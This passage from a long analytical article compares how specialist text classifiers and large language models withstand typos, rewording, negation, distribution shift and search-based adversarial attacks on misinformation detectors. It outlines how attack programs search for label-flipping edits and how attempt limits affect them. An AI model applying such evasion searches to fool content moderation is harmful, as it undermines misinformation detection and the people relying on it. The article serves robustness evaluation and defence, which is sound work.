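| Claude 3.5 | 64 | 68 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47 | 32 | −0.9 |

By this measure, all three LLMs were more robust than all three specialists. Claude looked the least robust by U, but it lost no accuracy overall and gained about 4 points on misspelled reviews. Typing errors shouldn't make a review easier to classify, so some of Claude's changes probably come from how it happened to answer the originals, for example with replies that the researchers' program couldn't read.

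Adding an opinion word to the review produced the second-highest U on sentiment, after negation. It changed 14.1% of answers on average, but the gains and losses in correct answers often cancelled out. BERT, for example, lost ten correct answers and gained nine. Some of the added words presumably supported the correct label, while others contradicted it and might have made a change of answer reasonable.

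### Specialists near chance on coreference

The specialists' U was highest on coreference, at 12% to 13%, but these scores are weak evidence about robustness because the specialists could barely do the task.

The paper doesn't give the original accuracy, but we can also calculate it from the weighted score. BERT scored −2.60 on 100 sentences with old-fashioned words. The only plausible match is a loss of 3 points, so log(A) / log(100) is 0.867 and the original accuracy, A, is about 54%. The same calculation on the other tests gives accuracies mostly between 45% and 60% for the specialists (guessing gets 50%) and mostly between 75% and 90% for the LLMs.

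In the first version of the study, negation lowered GPT-4o's weighted score on coreference by 10.7 and BERT's by only 2.7. The LLM appears less robust here because its accuracy was much higher to begin with.

The specialists may have chosen partly by the position of the names. Putting a sentence into the passive moves the names without changing the correct answer, yet it changed 35% to 41% of the specialists' answers, compared with 9.5% of GPT-5's. The specialists handled swaps of the two names better than this would suggest. Swapping changed the correct label in 82% of cases, but their U was only 19% to 31%, so they must have changed their answers to match most of the swaps.

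### Are LLMs more robust overall?

The paper's table for all tasks together gives an average U of about 9.5 for the specialists and 6.5 for the LLMs. These averages cover different tasks, however, because the LLMs were also tested on school mathematics problems (average U 2.9%) and on following detailed writing instructions (10.5%).

The table also averages over different tasks in different rows, and for the two groups of models within a row. The negation row covers sentiment and dialogue for the specialists, but adds mathematics for the LLMs. Including mathematics widens the gap between the groups from 5.4 points on the two shared tasks to 8.7 points. In the Singlish row, the specialists' figures come from coreference alone, while the LLMs' figures also include mathematics and writing instructions.

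A fairer comparison uses only the four tasks on which every model was tested and weights them equally. The averages calculated this way from the paper's separate tables are 8.9 for the specialists and 7.8 for the LLMs. This shrinks the gap from 3 percentage points to about 1.

| Tasks and models included | Specialists | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's table for all tasks | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Four shared tasks | 8.9 | 7.8 |
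| Without coreference | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Without coreference or the reasoning models | 7.7 | 6.5 |

The LLMs remain slightly more robust in every version, but the groups overlap: T5 (mean 8.3) was more robust than DeepSeek R1 (9.0). The comparison covers only three specialists and five LLMs, so a different choice of models could easily change a gap of one point.

The tables also show signs of errors. On the entity task, the specialists' figures for changes of length and style are identical, including the confidence intervals, which suggests that someone copied one row over the other. If their true U for style were similar to the LLMs', their average on this task would fall by about 0.3 points. Changing the capitals did not change any of BERT's answers on sentiment and dialogue, as expected from the version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, but the paper lists the version that doesn't.

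### Negation

Negation caused the highest average U on sentiment (19.1%) and dialogue (30.0%) and the second highest on coreference (24.4%). It had little effect on entities, since negating a sentence doesn't change which words are names.

On dialogue, negation changed the correct label in 41% of cases, so a model that ignored it would have a U of 41%. GPT-2 did barely better, at 39%. The two reasoning models did best, at 25%.

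The form of the negation also affects accuracy. In the first version of the study, replacing a word with its opposite, such as "afraid" with "fearless", lowered every model's accuracy on dialogues by roughly 30 points. On film reviews, double negation caused the largest average drop, although it was the hardest form for only one of the six models, Claude 3.5. Models tended to classify "not a ... work without considerable force and truth" as negative, although it is praise. Accuracy on reviews with double negation fell by about 35 points for Claude 3.5, 30 for T5 and 10 for Llama 3.1, but the test included only 20 such reviews, so the order of the models could be due to chance.

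The LLMs handled negation somewhat better than the specialists, with an average U of 16.9% against 22.9% on sentiment and 28.2% against 33.0% on dialogue. This agrees with the prediction that specialists are more likely to miss small edits that change the label. But the difference is far smaller than in the rule-based tests on paraphrases, where BERT missed every changed number. This may be partly because the specialists had seen many negated sentences in training. Film reviewers often write "not good", whereas few paraphrase training pairs differ only in a number.

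LLMs have had trouble with negation for some time. A 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, described in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at noticing negation, and were sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

### Fluent rewriting and spelling mistakes

Otmakhova and colleagues found that models are generally more sensitive to fluent changes than to corrupted text. The next table compares the average U of the three specialists and the five LLMs on the two binary tasks that every model could do well.

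| Change | Sentiment: specialists | Sentiment: LLMs | Dialogue: specialists | Dialogue: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Passive voice | 9.3 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Casual style | 7.7 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| Singlish | 9.1 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Swapped roles | 6.5 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 15.0 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 4.0 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 14.3 |

The LLMs' advantage was clearest when sentences were changed to the passive voice or a casual style. These changes probably make a sentence less like the specialists' training examples. On spelling, the two groups were within about 1 point of each other.

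LLMs did worse with unfamiliar names and objects, but some of the new labels for dialogues may be questionable. In one example, a conversation about Elvis Presley ends with the statement that the singer Googoosh grew up in Tehran. The researchers count it as a failure when a model doesn't recognise this as inconsistent with the conversation, but it could also be a change of subject.

Singlish caused different mistakes in different models. Claude 3.5 read "only" at the end of a sentence as a limitation, but in Singlish it can just add emphasis. On coreference, U for Singlish was 24.5% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for GPT-5, so a newer LLM may handle a dialect much better than an older one.

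Entities were the main exception to the pattern. Capital letters often mark names, and changing capitalization caused an average U of 11.5%, more than casual style or Singlish did. Deleting the space in "Divine Styler" also made models miss the name.

FLUKE's comparison of fluent and corrupted text is limited because the edits differ in size. A spelling test alters a letter or two in one word, while a Singlish version may change most of the sentence. Misspellings did far more damage in the Bangla study, where 10% to 40% of the words contained errors. FLUKE therefore shows that a single typo is less harmful than a full rewrite, but it does not show that models generally handle noise better than fluent language.

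*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that, among fluent changes, LLMs are more sensitive to changed words than to changed sentence structure. In FLUKE, by contrast, the passive voice had a larger effect than replaced words on all four tasks.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This might help it recover the meaning of an unusual text, but FLUKE's results are mixed. The table shows U averaged over the three specialists, the three ordinary LLMs and the two reasoning models.

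| Task | Specialists | Ordinary LLMs | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Coreference | 12.6 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Dialogue | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| Entities | 8.1 | 6.9 | 11.2 |

Temperature settings may explain part of the poor result on entities. The researchers ran the ordinary LLMs at temperature 0, at which a model nearly always picks the most probable next token. The reasoning models ran at their default temperature of 1, at which they choose tokens partly at random, so they could list different names even if the text had not changed.

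DeepSeek R1's scores support this explanation. Its U on entities was at least 8% for every kind of change, including mild ones like a single old-fashioned word, while the ordinary LLMs' lowest scores were between 1% and 3%. Running R1 twice on the original sentences would show how much of its U is random variation, but the paper reports no such test. Randomness can't have affected every test equally, since neither reasoning model changed any answers on the misspelled film reviews.

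Newer evidence shows that reasoning can make typing errors more harmful. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and at high effort. They used four benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics, and replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in 10% of the words. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Both conditions used the same model, so differences between models can't explain the result.

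One possible reason is that a misread word also distorts the reasoning that follows. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that perturbed questions lower the quality of models' written reasoning, and that reasoning helps mainly when the perturbation has not damaged it. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which asking for step-by-step reasoning made LLMs significantly more robust.

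Reasoning helps less in text classification. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven ways of prompting on five classification datasets. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically improved large models by 1% to 3%, and more elaborate methods often did no better than asking for the label directly. Many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. The texts were unperturbed, so the results don't show whether reasoning makes classification more robust.

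### Larger models

To measure the effect of model size, Otmakhova and colleagues ran three versions of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. This is the study's only comparison within one family of models, although the task is not text classification. The table gives U in percent.

| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Replaced words | 12 | 1 | 5 |
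| Passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Singlish | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The average more than halved between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but the largest model was no better than the 70-billion one. In the published version, Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size improves robustness only to surface-level changes. Their figures don't fit this well, because the 70-billion model was also much more stable than the smallest on replaced words, the passive voice and casual style. Negation is the clearest exception, but the figures for it are uncertain, with intervals of 15% to 31% for the smallest model and 11% to 26% for the 70-billion model.

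The smallest model may also have changed more answers because the problems were harder for it. When a model has low confidence in an answer, almost any edit can change that answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Other studies also found that size often helps but doesn't guarantee robustness. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, swapping letters still lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 13 points, but its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions was stable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* found that the effect of size depends heavily on the task.

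### Warning the model about the change

If unusual wording confuses an LLM, it might help to say in the prompt what is unusual. Otmakhova and colleagues gave GPT-5 a one-line notice before each edited text, for example that someone had changed it from the active to the passive voice. The table shows how the notice changed GPT-5's average U, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Task | Change in U (points) |
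|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.2 |
| Coreference | −0.6 |
| Dialogue | −0.5 |
| Entities | −1.9 |
| Mathematics | +1.0 |
| Writing instructions | +1.5 |

With the notices, the average over all six tasks improved by 0.2 points, which is too small to matter. The notices also did not solve the problem of negation, as U stayed the same on sentiment and rose by 3 points on dialogue. On the writing instructions, GPT-5 sometimes confused the notice with the instructions it had to follow. Earlier warnings to GPT-3.5 about typos, negation and other changes also gave no consistent benefit over ordinary worked examples.

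The entity task is the only one where notices may have helped, since U fell for 12 of the 17 kinds of change. But GPT-5's answers vary from run to run at temperature 1, and the researchers don't report repeated runs. A shop could hardly use such notices, because it would need to know how each customer's message differs from standard English before classifying it.

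## Tests with deliberately searched-for changes

A worst-case test uses a search program to find edits that fool a specific classifier, as a person trying to evade it might. In the tests described so far, researchers chose the edits without checking how a specific classifier reacted to them. LLMs should have an advantage in worst-case tests if specialists rely on a few words that a search can target. In the most detailed comparison, however, the ranking of the models depends on the kind of edit and how many attempts the search is allowed.

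### How a search differs from random noise

In outline, a typical search has four steps:

1. The program sends the original text to the classifier and records the label and its probability.
2. It tries small edits that should keep the meaning, such as a synonym, and records how each one changes the probability.
3. It keeps the edits that lower the probability most and builds on them.
4. It stops when the label changes or when it runs out of edits or attempts.

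Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, describe a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left", to which their classifier assigned a 95% probability of being propaganda. The search tried 26 versions, and changing "Despite" to "Given" lowered the probability to 45%, which changed the label.

A classifier that does well on random noise can still do badly against a search for edits that change its label. Suppose each possible edit independently has a 3% chance of changing model A's label and a 1.5% chance of changing model B's. A search that can try n edits then has a 1 − 0.97ⁿ chance of finding one that works on A and a 1 − 0.985ⁿ chance of finding one that works on B.

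| Edits tried | Model A: labels changed | Model B: labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 95% |

B is twice as robust as A to a single random edit, but the difference nearly disappears after 200 attempts. Real edits are not independent, and a search can combine them, so the actual figures would differ. The example still shows why a worst-case test result means little unless the number of attempts is reported.

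### Four misinformation tasks

Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark called BODEGA, which has about 400 test texts for each of four tasks. All four have two labels, credible and non-credible:

- Hyperpartisan news: does an article come from a strongly partisan source?
- Propaganda: does a sentence use a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving?
- Fact-checking: does a passage from Wikipedia support or refute a claim?
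- Rumours: does a Twitter thread start from a rumour?

The researchers trained four classifiers on each task. The smallest was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network with about a million parameters and no pretraining. The others were BERT and two sizes of Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the Gemma models with a memory-saving version of LoRA. BODEGA therefore compares specialists with fine-tuned LLMs, not prompted ones.

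Eight search programs attacked each classifier. They had access to its probabilities and unlimited attempts, which is more than a real platform would allow.

### The BODEGA score

Most worst-case tests set a limit on how much a search may change a text, then report the attack success rate. The right limit is hard to choose, so BODEGA scores each edited text by how close it stays to the original:

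BODEGA score = label change × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The label change is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. A separate model, BLEURT, scores similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 − (edits / length), where "edits" is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and "length" is the length of the longer text.

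Suppose changing "charged" to "debited" in the complaint about the double charge changes its classification from billing to technical fault. The change takes 5 single-character edits in a text of 69 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 5/69 = 0.93. If the BLEURT score for similarity of meaning is 0.85, the overall score is 1 × 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.79. If the search scored 0.79 on six complaints in ten and 0 on the rest, its average score would be 0.47.

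The score rates the attack, so a low score is good for the classifier. Multiplying by similarity prevents an attack from scoring high by replacing the text with a very different one. One program, which rewrote whole texts, changed Gemma 7B's label on every false claim that the model had correctly identified. It scored only 0.11 because the new texts had little in common with the originals.

In BODEGA's untargeted test, any change of label counts, even from wrong to right, so the share of changed labels is a flip rate. The targeted test uses only non-credible texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and searches for changes that make it label them credible. The share of changed labels is then an attack success rate, which is more relevant to content moderators.

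### BERT against the larger models

The table shows the score of the most successful search in the targeted test.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was the hardest model to attack on three of the four tasks. On fact-checking, the best search scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that smaller models may be the better choice where people try to evade a classifier.

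On fact-checking, Gemma 7B did better than BERT on the original texts but worse under attack. Its original F-score, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that are false, was 97%, against 94% for BERT. The best search found changes that made Gemma miss 80% of the false claims it had caught, compared with 62% for BERT. If each model's F-score is close to the share of false claims it originally caught, BERT would still catch about 36% of all false claims under attack and Gemma about 19%.

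The larger models were not better on every task, though. On rumours, Gemma 7B had an F-score of 72%, below BERT's 75%, and on propaganda Gemma 2B scored slightly below BERT.

BERT's advantage on three of the four tasks is also less certain than that count suggests. The gaps between BERT and Gemma 7B are only 0.03 on propaganda and 0.05 on rumours. If the test sets have the same mix of labels as the full datasets, these figures are based on at most about 120 propaganda sentences and 135 rumours, so both gaps could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in the table is on hyperpartisan news and favours the LLM, with the best search scoring 84% higher against BERT than against Gemma 7B.

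Part of that last gap may come from a preference for one label. The search changed 55% of Gemma 7B's labels on the partisan articles it had correctly identified, but 75% of its labels on all articles, so it must have changed well over 75% on the rest. We would expect this pattern from a model that tends to label articles hyperpartisan. Changing such a model's label on a partisan article is hard, but the model may also produce more false positives.

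### The ranking changes with the search

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used the same four tasks and kinds of model but allowed only 50 attempts per text. They chose this limit because estimates of social media sites' posting limits range from 10 to 100 posts per user a day. They compared their own program, which used an LLM to propose the edits, with three others. The next table gives the score of the best search under each set of conditions, with BERT first and Gemma 7B second.

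| Task | Targeted, no limit | Untargeted, no limit | Untargeted, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.21 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| Fact-checking | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.30 |
| Rumours | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.15 |

BERT was harder to attack on three tasks in the first column and on two in each of the others. The fact-checking results show that this ranking is unreliable. With 50 attempts, the best search scored 26% higher against BERT than against Gemma 7B, nearly the reverse of the 27% result.

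The limit on attempts made far more difference than the choice of model. With unlimited attempts, BERT-ATTACK, a program that replaces words with suggestions from BERT, changed 96% of BERT's labels on news articles and 75% of Gemma 7B's. With 50 attempts, it changed none of either model's labels. The articles average about 700 words, so the program uses up its attempts testing which words matter before it edits anything. On fact-checking, where texts are much shorter, the limit cut its success rate from 77% to 31% against BERT and from 85% to 33% against Gemma 7B.

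For a company that runs a classifier, limiting how often one user can resubmit a text may therefore be more useful than replacing the model. But a limit wouldn't stop someone who could train a similar classifier and test changes on that instead.

### Misspelled words and replaced words

The kind of edit also affects how many labels change. The table shows the share of labels that two of the eight programs changed in the untargeted test without a limit. One program alters characters, and the other, BERT-ATTACK, replaces words.

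| Task | Altered characters: BERT | Altered characters: Gemma 7B | Replaced words: BERT | Replaced words: Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 29% | 18% | 96% | 75% |
| Propaganda | 36% | 12% | 70% | 67% |
| Fact-checking | 53% | 6% | 77% | 85% |
| Rumours | 23% | 12% | 44% | 52% |

Altering characters changed fewer of Gemma 7B's labels than the other model's on every task, and the difference was very large on fact-checking. This fits the evidence that ordinary typing errors usually reduce LLMs' accuracy less than encoders'. When words were replaced, each model did better on two tasks.

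BERT's strong result in the targeted test therefore depends on judging each model by the single best search program. Averaged over all eight programs, Gemma 7B's targeted score was lower than BERT's on every task except rumours. In the untargeted test, Gemma 7B's average was lower than BERT's on three tasks and about the same on rumours.

The result of the most successful search program is a better guide to the worst case than the average across programs, because an attacker can choose the program that works best. Even that result understates the danger, since a determined attacker could try other programs on the texts where the first one failed. The average is more informative about a careless attacker, or about which model has fewer kinds of weakness.

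### When the edit changes the right answer

A search stops at any edit that changes the classifier's label, even if the edit also changes the correct label. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring edited texts for each task from BERT-ATTACK's untargeted attacks on the BiLSTM. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer hold. Eight of these came from rumour detection and five from fact-checking. One edit changed 1986 to 1987 in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986. The edited claim is false, so a classifier that changes its label from "supports" to "refutes" is right, but BODEGA counts it as fooled.

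This could make a model look less robust because it is better at detecting changes in meaning. If Gemma 7B detects changed dates and names more reliably than BERT does, it will change its label more often on such texts. The effect should be smaller in the targeted test, where an edit would have to make a false claim true, but changing one word can sometimes do that. BODEGA's false claims include "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica", and replacing "only" with "also" would make it much more defensible. Since the researchers read only texts altered to fool the BiLSTM, nobody knows how much of the 27% gap comes from such edits.

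The similarity ratings don't solve the problem, because Przybyła and colleagues report that automatic ratings agreed poorly with human judgements in an earlier competition to find such edits. Judging whether an edit keeps the meaning is hard for people too. When two linguists compared pairs of edited texts, they agreed on which text kept the meaning better in only 75% of the cases where both had a clear preference.

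### Testing one model on another's weak points

Searching separately against every classifier takes a lot of compute, so many studies search against one model and reuse the edited texts on the others. This gives the other models an unfair advantage.

Suppose two models are equally robust, and each gets 10% of edited texts wrong, independently of the other. A researcher searches against the first model and keeps only the edits that fool it. The first model then scores 0% on the resulting test, while the second scores 90%. The whole difference comes from how the researcher selected the texts. In practice, models share some weaknesses, so the second model would score below 90%, but still higher than the first.

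*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), or AdvGLUE, is a well-known test of this kind. Its examples come from attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models across standard language tasks, including sentiment and inference, and people removed edits that changed the right answer. This human checking makes its labels more trustworthy than BODEGA's but doesn't remove the selection problem. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT did better on most of AdvGLUE than the smaller and older models it was compared with, though it still made many errors. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT was more robust than encoders, because nobody had searched for edits that fool ChatGPT.

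DecodingTrust partly addressed this with AdvGLUE++, a set of texts found by attacking open LLMs such as Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the original AdvGLUE, but some of the AdvGLUE++ texts often misled both models. Texts found by attacking one LLM may fool another LLM more often than texts found by attacking BERT. The search did not target GPT-4 itself, so GPT-4 could be more vulnerable than the test suggests.

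In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both prompted as classifiers. An older attack misled the models in about 1% of cases or fewer, while attacks that used the models' answers to guide the search succeeded in 25% to 100%.

A fair comparison of a specialist with a prompted LLM would run the same searches against both, allow the same number of attempts, and have people check the labels. None of these studies does all three. BODEGA comes closest to matching the searches, but its LLMs had been trained on the task.

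### Text attacks on graph models

Transfer also affects the benchmark in *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which uses linked texts, such as papers that cite one another or books that people often buy together. A model must classify each text and can use both the text itself and the texts linked to it. None of the 13 models had been trained on the datasets used in the test.

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, an LLM receives the text and its neighbours in an ordinary prompt. In the second, the LLM also receives the links in a compressed numerical form. The third is a graph neural network, which combines information from linked texts and then compares the result with a description of each category.

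In the main test, an LLM rewrote 10%, 20% or 40% of the test texts. After the rewriting, the two LLM-based designs lost an average of 21.2% and 20.3% of their original accuracy, compared with 8.3% for the graph networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM-based models are more vulnerable to attacks on text, and that stronger LLMs are more vulnerable than weaker ones.

But the rewriting did not preserve the label. The prompt required the LLM to write a text outside the original category and as different as possible from the original. If a paper about neural networks now reads like one about genetic algorithms, a classifier that assigns it to genetic algorithms is correct.

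The size of the losses supports this reading. The researchers replaced 23% of the texts on average over the three levels. The three stronger LLMs in the prompted design lost between 22% and 24% of their accuracy, about as much as expected if they nearly always classified by the new text. The graph networks lost less because they could still use the unchanged neighbours. This helps if someone has tampered with a text, but an ordinary classifier has no neighbours to use.

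Zhang and colleagues also tried TextFooler, a search program designed to replace words without changing the meaning. They ran it against MiniLM, a small text encoder, and gave the same edited texts to all 13 models. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy.

| Design | Rewriting by an LLM | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| LLM that reads everything as text | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| LLM with compressed links | 20.3% | 7.3% |
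| Graph neural network | 8.3% | 4.1% |

The prompted LLMs lost the least accuracy under TextFooler, but this doesn't prove that they are robust, because the search targeted MiniLM and not them. The researchers attribute the small losses to edits that were too closely fitted to the model under attack. GraphCLIP, a graph network that uses MiniLM to process text, lost the most of all 13 models, at 9.7%, as expected if the edits work best against MiniLM. Another graph network that uses MiniLM lost only 2.8%, but its accuracy was very low to begin with.

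The first column measures how far a model's predictions follow a change in the text's subject, and the second measures how well attacks on a small encoder transfer to other models, so neither supports a general claim that LLMs are easier to fool with text.

### Attack success rates of 94% and zero

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a much larger difference between models. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, an attack success rate of (48 − 3) / 48 = 93.75%. Its success rate was 0% against both RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5, which was trained to follow instructions.

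BERT's result is hard to use because its starting accuracy was 48%, which is no better than guessing on a task with two equally common labels. A properly trained BERT model gets more than 90% on film reviews, so something probably went wrong in training, or the model was unsuited to the task. Overturning predictions that were right by chance shows little about how a working classifier would cope.

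The rates of exactly 0% are just as suspicious, because in BODEGA's untargeted test the same program changed between 36% and 94% of the labels for every model and task. They could mean that the search failed to run properly or that the classifier gave every text the same label. Accuracy on each label would help distinguish these explanations.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that specialists and LLMs differ in robustness. RoBERTa-base is a small encoder with nearly the same design as BERT, so the widest possible gap in the study is between two models of the same kind.

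### Size and adversarial training

In BODEGA's targeted test, the BiLSTM was the easiest model to attack on every task, so moving from a model without pretraining to BERT seems to have helped. Gemma 7B is much larger than BERT but was not consistently more robust. Those models also differ in architecture, pretraining and tuning method, so BODEGA can't isolate the effect of size.

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models of many sizes from the same family on tasks such as spam detection and film review classification, then searched automatically for input changes that made the models misclassify. Larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training, but they benefited more from it.

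Adversarial training resembles training on misspelled text, except that the added examples come from a search-based attack on the model itself. The retrained model will have other weak points, so the developer repeats the search and the training several times.

In a later version of the work, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power, because training on each example took more computation. Giving the search more computing power steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. In these experiments, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, though the trends suggested that this could eventually reverse for very large models.

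The searches in that work mostly added strings of tokens to a text instead of rewording it, so the results may not carry over exactly to synonyms and typing errors. They could explain why BODEGA found no clear trend with model size, since none of its models had adversarial training. Adversarial training seems to be more effective on larger models, but they still seem to need it. That favours a fine-tuned LLM over a small specialist when a developer has the resources to train it repeatedly, but it doesn't help someone who can only prompt a hosted model.

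## Tests on new domains and professional text

A classifier can fail on unaltered texts because they come from a different source than its training examples. This distribution shift should favour prompted LLMs, which are not fitted to the original source. LLMs usually beat specialist models trained on a different dataset from the test data, but in two hospital studies, specialist models lost little or no accuracy when applied at another hospital.

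### Effective robustness

On new sources too, the accuracy drop alone can make weaker models look robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) instead uses effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the new source with what its accuracy on familiar text would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new source − predicted accuracy on the new source

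The prediction comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models. Suppose the shop trains several specialists on emails, then tests them on emails and on chat messages. Those that score 80% on emails score about 66% on chat, and those that score 90% score about 72%. The fitted line is:

predicted chat accuracy = 0.6 × email accuracy + 18

The shop then compares one of the specialists with a prompted LLM.

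| | Specialist | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on emails | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on chat | 72% | 71% |
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 9 points |
| Predicted accuracy on chat | 72% | 66% |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | +5 points |

The LLM's accuracy drops 9 points less than the specialist's. The LLM's lower starting accuracy explains 4 of those points, because a specialist that scored 80% on emails would lose 14 points instead of 18. The other 5 points are the LLM's effective robustness. The specialist is still slightly more accurate on chat.

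This method needs a reliable linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that many shifts produce one but some do not. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the same for text by varying the size and training of fine-tuned models. As accuracy on the familiar source rose, accuracy on new sources rose steadily for sentiment, fell and then rose on one inference test, and only fell on one set of toxic comments.

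Effective robustness can also mislead when the models were trained on different data. The shop's emails are familiar to the specialist but not to the LLM. The LLM's lower email score lowers its predicted chat score, which makes its effective robustness look higher. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem by using several familiar test sets. For someone choosing between the two models, accuracy on the new source is the safer comparison.

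### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on new sources

The best-known comparisons are from 2022 and 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 and a small RoBERTa on reading comprehension, using six familiar sources and six new ones. On the new sources, RoBERTa's F1 score fell from 81.6 to 62.1, while GPT-3's fell from 79.8 to 77.2. GPT-3 had eight worked examples in its prompt, and its score on the new sources was the same whether the examples came from a familiar source or a new one.

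Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion after testing more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Prompted models were more robust to text from new sources than fully fine-tuned ones. Across many of the other variations they tried, accuracy on new text depended only on accuracy on familiar text.

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, covers text classification more directly. Each task has one large, familiar dataset for training and three datasets from new sources for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent on two of the tasks. The two GPT models were prompted without examples.

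| Test set | Specialist: T5-large | Fine-tuned T5-3B | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews (familiar) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 |
| Sentences written to fool a model | 47.4 | 51.1 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Tweets | 49.9 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Film reviews | 75.2 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Inference: MNLI (familiar) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Pairs written to fool a model | 36.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 46.8 |
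| Contracts | 37.1 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 50.8 |
| Pairs generated by GPT-3 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 49.0 |

The specialist model outperformed the LLMs on both familiar datasets but trailed them on most of the new ones. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for familiar text and prompted LLMs for text from new sources.

However, their choice of new sources favours the LLMs. They trained T5-large on the familiar dataset, tested it on the candidates and gave priority to those where it lost the most accuracy. They left out three other review datasets on which the Amazon-trained model scored between 89% and 96%, partly because the texts were too similar to others. This makes the test harder for T5-large than for its competitors, just as edits found by attacking one model are harder for that model than for others.

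The LLMs' lead also varied on ordinary text. It was 17 to 18 points on tweets but only 2 on film reviews. On inference, a larger fine-tuned model, T5-3B, did best. It averaged 51.9% over the three new sources, compared with 48.9% for the better of the two GPT models.

BOSS's results on toxic comments are hard to interpret. One model scored 10.6% on the familiar comments and 80.9% on an adversarial set, while another scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The first model probably labeled nearly every comment toxic and the second almost none. If so, a model could score about 90% on the familiar comments by labeling them all non-toxic, or about 80% on the adversarial ones by labeling them all toxic. The specialist's 88.6% on the familiar comments and gpt-3.5-turbo's 80.6% on the adversarial ones are no better than that.

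### Emotion datasets in 2026

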